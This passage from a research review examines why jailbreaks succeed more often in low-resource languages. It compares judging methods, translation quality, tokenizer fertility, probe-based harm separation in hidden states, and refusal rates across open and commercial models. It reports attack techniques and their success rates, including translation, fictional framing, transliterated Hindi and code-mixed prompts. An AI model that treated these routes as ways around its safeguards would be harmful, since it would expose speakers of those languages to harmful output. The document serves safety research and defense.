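| Trained classifier | 50 | 80 | 58 |
| Qwen3 evaluator | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Translation is rated close to a perfect jailbreak by the first method and almost useless by the last. The Qwen3 evaluator isn't stricter for every attack. For DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scenario, it classified 37% of cases as successes, while the trained classifier found none. According to the paper, only independent labels for individual responses could show which method is making the mistakes.

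Many of the disputed answers are probably confused. Zhao, Hu and colleagues count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, as do Ifebi and colleagues, so even an irrelevant paragraph in Swahili counts as a success.

If only harmful answers count as successes, poor language skills lower the jailbreak success rate. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that in models without official multilingual support, attacks generally succeeded more often in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. It attributes the low rates in languages such as Swahili to the models' inability to write coherent text. Marx and Dunaiski likewise suspect that poor translation, not stronger safeguards, lowered the rate of harmful answers in some languages when they translated whole conversations.

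*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found a similar effect with long role-play prompts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused these more often in several other languages than in English, by 28 and 41 percentage points in Bengali. When they did answer, their average harmfulness score out of 100 was lower outside English, falling from 73 to 51 for Llama and from 73 to 55 for Qwen. The paper attributes this to the models following complicated role-plays less well in other languages. It also limited answers to 768 tokens, which cut off more answers in scripts that need more tokens and made those answers look less harmful.

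These problems can change the direction of a correlation. As a model's knowledge of a language declines, the share of prompts it doesn't refuse may keep rising, while the share it answers harmfully rises and then falls because the model can no longer write a useful answer. If separation also declines, the separation measured in the same hidden states would correlate negatively with the share of prompts not refused and weakly, or even positively, with the share answered harmfully.

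Oppong and colleagues measure refusal by the probability of a standard refusal phrase instead of using judges, but separation predicts little on this measure too. Averaged over Llama, Mistral and Qwen, Swahili and Twi retained about 6% of the English harm signal and Hausa almost none. Yet the average refusal probability was 3.6% in Hausa and only 0.2% in Swahili and Twi. The team acknowledges that garbled output can lower these probabilities. The refusal phrases may also be more natural in some languages than in others.

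### Averages over languages and single prompts

Even with a perfect judge, most of these studies would have too few languages. A study needs about 20 languages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.6. Aziz and colleagues' 23 languages would be enough if each counted as separate evidence, but French, Spanish and Italian are closely related and all have plenty of training text, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated languages would.

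Averages also don't show whether the harmfulness score predicts which individual prompts a model will answer. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful prompts in English and 80% in Amharic, and the average score is much lower in Amharic. Across the two languages, lower scores go with more jailbreaks. But within Amharic, the model might answer 80% of the high-scoring prompts and 80% of the low-scoring ones. The score would then not help predict which Amharic prompts the model answers, and something else about Amharic would have to explain the higher jailbreak rate.

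Wang and colleagues come closest to testing individual prompts. They shifted answered prompts towards refused ones, and also shifted refused prompts towards answered ones. After the second shift, the models answered 20% to 70% of the prompts they had refused. But this doesn't show that earlier layers had represented the answered prompts as less harmful.

Aziz and colleagues found that, in their repaired models, the harmful prompts that still got through were closer to the classifier's decision boundary than those the repair had fixed. So ambiguous prompts fail more often, but in Qwen the classifier had correctly labelled most of the prompts that still got through.

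Varying the form of a prompt within one language would also help distinguish between the two explanations, and Minionese already contains suitable prompts. Llama complied with 15% of harmful prompts in ordinary Hindi translation, 48% when they were translated into Hindi, back into English and into Hindi again, and 99% when the Hindi was written in Latin letters. The amount of Hindi in the training data is the same in all three cases. Ifebi and colleagues believe that changing the script destroys the harm signal. If they are right, separation should be much smaller for Hindi in Latin letters.

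They expect no such drop when only the harmful phrase in an English prompt is translated. Llama complied with 82% of these mixed prompts in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu, and the team thinks the prompts work by confusing the model about which language the prompt is in. If so, separation would predict the success of some translated jailbreaks but not others.

### A test on single prompts

A proper test would record, for every harmful prompt in every language, how clearly the model marks it as harmful and whether the model then answers it. PolyRefuse would supply 572 prompts in 23 languages, or 13,156 observations per model instead of five. A simple model for the data is

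log-odds(answered) = a(language) + c(prompt) + β × s(prompt, language)

Here s is the number of standard deviations by which a prompt's harmfulness score exceeds the average score of harmless prompts in the same language. The term c accounts for some prompts being easier to get answered than others, whatever the language, and a accounts for differences between languages that the scores don't explain. Researchers should take the scores at the last token of the instruction, where they are less likely to reflect a decision to refuse.

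If weak separation explains the jailbreaks, β should be clearly negative, and languages should hardly differ after controlling for the scores. In Language B, few harmful prompts score three standard deviations above the harmless average, but one that does has a score of 10, and the language model refuses it as it would in English. If the scores have only shifted, large differences between languages should remain. A prompt in Language A that is three standard deviations above the harmless average scores only 5, so the language model answers it, but it refuses the equivalent English prompt, which scores 8.

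Like the probe experiment proposed earlier, this test would need matched prompts and native speakers to check the translations. The speakers could also sort the responses into refusals, harmful answers, irrelevant answers and incoherent text, so that researchers could analyse harmful answers separately from confused ones. A comprehension check, such as asking the model to restate each request in English, would identify prompts the model had not understood.

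The same analysis could then include the reward gap, translation quality and resource tier as alternative predictors. The fairest comparison would fit the statistical model on some languages and use it to predict which prompts succeed in the others. If harmfulness scores improved those predictions beyond what resource tier alone achieved, the separation gap would be a useful warning sign for untested languages.

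## Pretraining data, tokenization and model size

A language's resource tier predicts jailbreak success almost as well as the best measure of separation, but it isn't clear what a tier measures. Developers rarely publish how much text in each language they train a model on, so researchers can't directly check whether a model separates harmful from harmless Amharic prompts poorly because it was trained on little Amharic. Instead, they sort languages into tiers using public statistics.

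### Substitutes for the training data

Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy for its presence in pretraining data, and acknowledge that the proxy is coarse. Developers filter web pages, add other sources and sometimes include extra text in particular languages, so the share in a given model's data may be quite different. The amount of text in a language also depends on the size of the whole dataset. A 0.1% share is 2 billion tokens in a dataset of 2 trillion and 15 billion in one of 15 trillion.

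Balani and Panda take their tiers from classifications of the training data for NLLB-200, the system that also translated their prompts. A language with little NLLB data is therefore likely to get both a low tier and poor translations, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

The four tiers in Minionese reflect the availability of training data, but Ifebi and colleagues give no cut-offs between them. Ivanova objects that Wang and colleagues present Polish and Thai as mid- or low-resource examples alongside Yoruba, although both have far more language technology than Yoruba does.

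The table shows where some languages end up.

| Language | Common Crawl share | NLLB-200 data | Minionese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | High | – | Tier 2 of 4 |
| Vietnamese | High | Medium | – |
| Korean | Medium | – | Tier 2 of 4 |
| Arabic | Medium | Medium | Tier 2 of 4 |
| Hindi | Medium | Medium | Tier 3 of 4 |
| Swahili | Low | Low | Tier 3 of 4 |
| Yoruba | Low | – | Tier 4 of 4 |

Minionese puts Japanese and Korean in the same resource tier, but grouping languages by their share of Common Crawl puts them in different tiers. The same is true of Hindi and Swahili. Because studies define tiers differently, their averages for "medium-resource languages" can't be compared.

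### The gradient in the hidden states

In Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC is on average 0.003 lower on Balani and Panda's hard prompts than on their easy ones in English, and 0.276 lower in low-resource languages. The drop grows by factors of about 6, 2.5 and 7 from one language tier to the next, though they describe each increase as roughly tenfold.

The high- and medium-resource tiers overlap. Mandarin, a high-resource language, lost more than Vietnamese, a medium-resource one. In Aya-Expanse-8B, Mandarin lost more than both Vietnamese and Hindi, and French did slightly better on the hard prompts. Moving Vietnamese to the high tier, where its Common Crawl share would put it, barely changes the result, with the high and medium tiers averaging 0.018 and 0.054.

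Only the low tier stands clearly apart, and the AUROC scale exaggerates the jump, because it compresses differences near 1. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROCs on the hard prompts translate into these distances:

| Tier | Average drop in AUROC | Average distance on hard prompts (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.003 | 3.9 |
| High | 0.017 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 0.042 | 2.5 |
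| Low | 0.276 | 0.8 |

By this measure, separation already declines in the upper tiers, and the last drop is about two to three times as large as the others. A developer who looked only at AUROC could easily miss the earlier declines.

Swahili is the outlier in its Minionese tier, and Ifebi and colleagues conclude from this that resource tier is "an imperfect proxy for safety risk". Swahili isn't an outlier in Balani and Panda's low tier, since its AUROC on the hard prompts is almost the same as Telugu's.

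### Different models in the same language

A language's share of Common Crawl is the same for every model, so it can't explain the large differences between models. In the low-resource languages, Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, more than twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma refused 86.2% in Swahili, close to Qwen's 89.5% in English. All three models received the same translations, so bad translation can't explain Gemma's lead either.

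The models seem to agree somewhat about which languages are hardest when the languages are ranked by selectivity. Across the six low-resource languages, Llama's ranking has a correlation of 0.71 with Qwen's and 0.77 with Gemma's, while the correlation between Qwen's and Gemma's is 0.37. When the languages are ranked by refusal rate, the correlation between Qwen and Gemma is −0.43. Qwen refused most often in Yoruba and Gemma in Swahili, but many of Qwen's refusals in Yoruba were of harmless prompts. Six languages are too few for a firm conclusion, but the language seems to affect the ranking more than the level of selectivity, which depends heavily on the model.

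The hidden states differ less. Aziz and colleagues trained classifiers on high-resource data plus a few examples from one low-resource language. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of the prompts it flags that are harmful. The table compares these scores with the unmodified models' selectivity.

| Model | Selectivity | F1, same language | F1, another low-resource language |
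|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 0.804 | 0.628 |

Gemma leads on every measure. Qwen is ahead of Llama in the hidden states but behind it in selectivity. For Llama, using examples from one low-resource language to classify prompts in another often worked no better than labelling every test prompt harmful, which would give an F1 of about 0.70. Transfer between languages also did not consistently follow language family or script. Between Swahili and Yoruba, both Niger-Congo languages, it varied considerably from model to model.

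Gemma's developers may have used more text in these languages, a better tokenizer or broader safety training. The three models differ in all of these, so comparing the models can't show which factor matters.

### Tokenizer fertility

Developers build a tokenizer by merging the sequences of characters or bytes that occur most often in a sample of text. A common English word usually becomes a single token. If the sample contains little Amharic, most Amharic words stay split into several tokens. The average number of tokens per word is called the tokenizer's fertility.

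Balani and Panda count how many tokens the translated prompts use per word of the English original. On Qwen, this is 1.07 in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu, so a request of 12 English words takes about 13 tokens in Mandarin and 98 in Telugu. In Telugu, the model has to assemble each word from its pieces and carry the meaning across many more tokens to the end of the prompt. Balani and Panda suggest that this may weaken the harm signal at the last token, where they measure it.

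They compared fertility with resource tier as an explanation for the drop in AUROC. In the table, "translation" is the back-translation score.

| Correlation with the drop in AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Tier, controlling for translation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Tier, controlling for translation and fertility | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Fertility, controlling for translation and tier | 0.56 | 0.55 |

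Fertility alone correlates significantly with the drop in Aya (p = 0.029) but not in Qwen (p = 0.093). Adding fertility to the analysis roughly halves the tier effect, and neither variable is then significant in either model.

This result mostly reflects the small number of languages. With nine languages and two control variables, the test has five degrees of freedom, so a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. The published figures also imply a correlation of about 0.7 between tier and fertility after controlling for translation, which makes their effects hard to separate. Either one could have a large effect that this test didn't detect.

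On Qwen, Hindi has a fertility of 5.34, slightly above Amharic's 5.16, but its AUROC drops by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Splitting words into many pieces evidently doesn't destroy the separation if the model knows the language well enough. Balani and Panda treat Hindi as an exception in Aya too, but its fertility there is only 3.93, about half of Amharic's 8.06, so the fertility explanation would predict a smaller drop.

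Telugu is a second exception, which the paper doesn't discuss. It has the highest fertility in both models, yet its AUROC drops only about half as much as Amharic's. Amharic and Telugu are also both more fragmented in Aya than in Qwen, but their AUROC drops are smaller in Aya, which is further evidence against fertility as the main cause. This evidence isn't decisive, because the two models were trained differently.

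Oppong and colleagues also think that heavy fragmentation by the tokenizer, particularly in Amharic, probably distorts the hidden states before a model reaches the stage where it would refuse. Native speakers saw Qwen2.5 answer Amharic prompts with corrupted script or switch to Chinese or Japanese. Those answers suggest that the model handles Amharic badly, but they don't show whether the tokenizer or a lack of training text is the cause.

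To test the effect of fertility, Balani and Panda propose adding vocabulary for languages such as Telugu and Amharic, or retraining the tokenizer, and then repeating the probe measurements. But the model would need further training on text in those languages to learn what the new tokens mean, so the change would reduce fertility and add data at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same text with the old tokenizer.

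### Adding text in African languages

The LoDNA study comes closest to testing the effect of added data. It compares Qwen2.5-7B with AfriqueQwen-8B, which developers made through continued pretraining, meaning they trained an existing model further to predict text in African languages.

Comparing AfriqueQwen with Qwen2.5 doesn't isolate the effect of extra training data, because AfriqueQwen doesn't appear to be built on Qwen2.5. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of continued pretraining for African languages, lists AfriqueQwen beside Qwen3-8B, which is presumably its base model. The table gives that study's benchmark scores for English and the four LoDNA languages.

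| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 | 33.8 | 36.6 | 33.1 | 75.2 |
| AfriqueQwen-4B | 49.9 | 44.5 | 49.3 | 31.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 34.5 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 77.8 |
| AfriqueQwen-8B | 56.3 | 48.2 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.4 | 37.0 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 82.4 |
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 59.4 | 52.8 | 61.6 | 31.7 | 80.7 |

The further training helped more than a larger model did in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, where AfriqueQwen-4B outscored Qwen3-14B. Neither improved scores in Twi.

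These scores measure ability rather than how well the models separate harmful from harmless prompts, for which Oppong and colleagues offer only two-dimensional plots. In AfriqueQwen, as in the other models, prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic generally formed compact clusters by language instead of overlapping with harmful English prompts. If more text were enough to give these languages the English representation of harm, the Hausa and Amharic clusters should have moved towards the English one.

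But the plots are weak evidence that added text doesn't help. They show each model's hidden states on a plane chosen from its English prompts, so separation outside that plane may not be visible. Oppong and colleagues used AfriqueQwen only for visual comparison and report neither a cosine similarity nor a retained component for it. They also took its hidden states from layer 20 instead of layer 16. This probably matters little, because both layers are a little over halfway through their networks if AfriqueQwen has the same 36 layers as Qwen3-8B.

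AfriqueQwen also has no safety tuning, while Qwen2.5 does, so safety training could create or hide a difference between them. The lack of safety tuning also makes AfriqueQwen's refusals uninformative. Native speakers found that it complied with harmful requests even in English. They also rated its understanding of Amharic as weak, despite the 15-point gain on the benchmark, and in Twi it copied prompts and inserted Bible verses.

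### Hidden states in larger models

Almost all the known measurements of separation in low-resource languages come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Aziz et al. and Oppong et al. both list this as a limitation.

Results from larger models don't show a clear improvement. The silhouette score for Yoruba was much lower in Ivanova's test of Qwen2.5-14B than in Wang and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the larger model separates harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts less well, although it complied with somewhat fewer of the harmful ones. But the two studies used different layers, so model size may not explain the lower score.

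Kompella and Mahajan tested a larger model, Sarvam-30B, and describe its harm signal as weak. The signal peaked in layer 9, where the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 0.95 standard deviations apart, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.75. Models a quarter of the size do better in Amharic on easy prompts. The low figure is more likely due to the pairs of similar prompts that Kompella and Mahajan used than to the model's size.

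Yang and colleagues provide the only known comparison across several sizes of one model family in a low-resource language. It is their test of the LASA harm classifier in Swahili on the Qwen2.5 series. The models listed in their paper range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If M is a model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions in Swahili, the classifier's accuracy follows

accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−bM))

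where a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Here c is the highest accuracy the classifier can approach, and each extra point of Swahili knowledge closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to it. The curve accounts for 98.8% of the variation between models. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a curve with three adjustable constants can fit a handful of steadily rising points closely.

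The formula includes knowledge of Swahili but not parameter count. If it holds more widely, larger models should separate harmful from harmless prompts better only in languages where size also improves knowledge of the language. Among the Qwen3 models, separation would then improve with size in Amharic but not in Twi.

Choosing which layer to examine is also harder when comparing models of different sizes. The layer where representations are most alike across languages is 68% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 45% of the way through Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3, it is deeper in the larger model, at 58% in the 8B model and 66% in the 32B one. Taking hidden states at the same relative depth in every model could make this difference in position look like an effect of size.

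No one has yet published comparable measurements across sizes for Gemma 3 and the larger Llama models. Faruna's results for Llama-3.1-70B are refusal rates under steering, which don't show how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts internally.

### Refusals by frontier models

Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of the leading commercial models, so the evidence on those models is only about refusals. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark grounded in African cultures, covers English and seven African languages. The table gives the percentage of prompts that three models refused when testers asked directly, without a jailbreak template.

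| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9 | 71.7 | 73.2 |
| Amharic | 38.5 | 46.1 | 54.2 |
| Hausa | 59.5 | 66.2 | 74.3 |
| Igbo | 52.2 | 35.0 | 73.2 |
| Chichewa | 57.1 | 53.6 | 74.1 |
| Swahili | 60.4 | 60.6 | 73.8 |
| Xhosa | 58.3 | 30.0 | 72.9 |
| Yoruba | 47.2 | 60.1 | 68.2 |

Grok 4.3 refused about as often in five of the African languages as in English, but its refusal rate was 19 percentage points lower in Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5, also a 2026 model, refused less than half as often in Igbo and Xhosa as in English. The margins of error are around five points, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

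These figures don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers. *TukaBench* sorts responses that aren't refusals into two further groups, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of harmful answers.

Absolute refusal rates on *TukaBench* and PolyRefuse aren't comparable because the two use different prompts and judges. Expressing each model's refusal rate as a percentage of its English rate allows a rough comparison.

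| Model | Amharic | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 74 | 101 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 85 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 89 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74 | 88 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 26 | 49 |

The commercial models, whose sizes are secret but probably far greater, keep much more of their English refusal rate in low-resource languages than Llama and Qwen do. So does Gemma, which has 9 billion parameters. It matches Grok in Amharic and roughly matches GPT-4o in Swahili and Yoruba. A small model can therefore keep most of its English refusal rate in a low-resource language. We can't tell from Grok's answers whether it does so well because it separates the prompts better or because its developers trained it to refuse in more languages.

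### An experiment on data and size

Researchers could study the effects of training data and model size together using Qwen3 and AfriqueQwen, which both come in versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They could measure separation in all six models with matched prompts in the four LoDNA languages, using an English probe and a probe trained in each language. The Qwen3 models should be the same versions that AfriqueQwen's developers used.

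If training text improves separation, AfriqueQwen should separate harmful from harmless prompts better than Qwen3 in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, but not in Twi, where its benchmark scores didn't rise. If AfriqueQwen kept Qwen3's tokenizer, fertility (the average number of tokens per word) would be the same in both models and couldn't explain any difference. Hausa would help isolate the effect of size, because Qwen3's score there rises by only about three points between the 4B and 14B models, so a large gain in separation between them would have to come from something other than better Hausa.

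Testing the effect on refusals would need a second stage, in which researchers gave all six models the same safety training in English and measured both separation and refusals again. If the models pretrained on more African-language text then refused more harmful prompts in Amharic, without refusing more harmless ones, better separation would be a plausible reason.

This experiment wouldn't show how much text is enough. To find that out, researchers would have to train small models from scratch on collections that differ only in their share of one language, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% Swahili.
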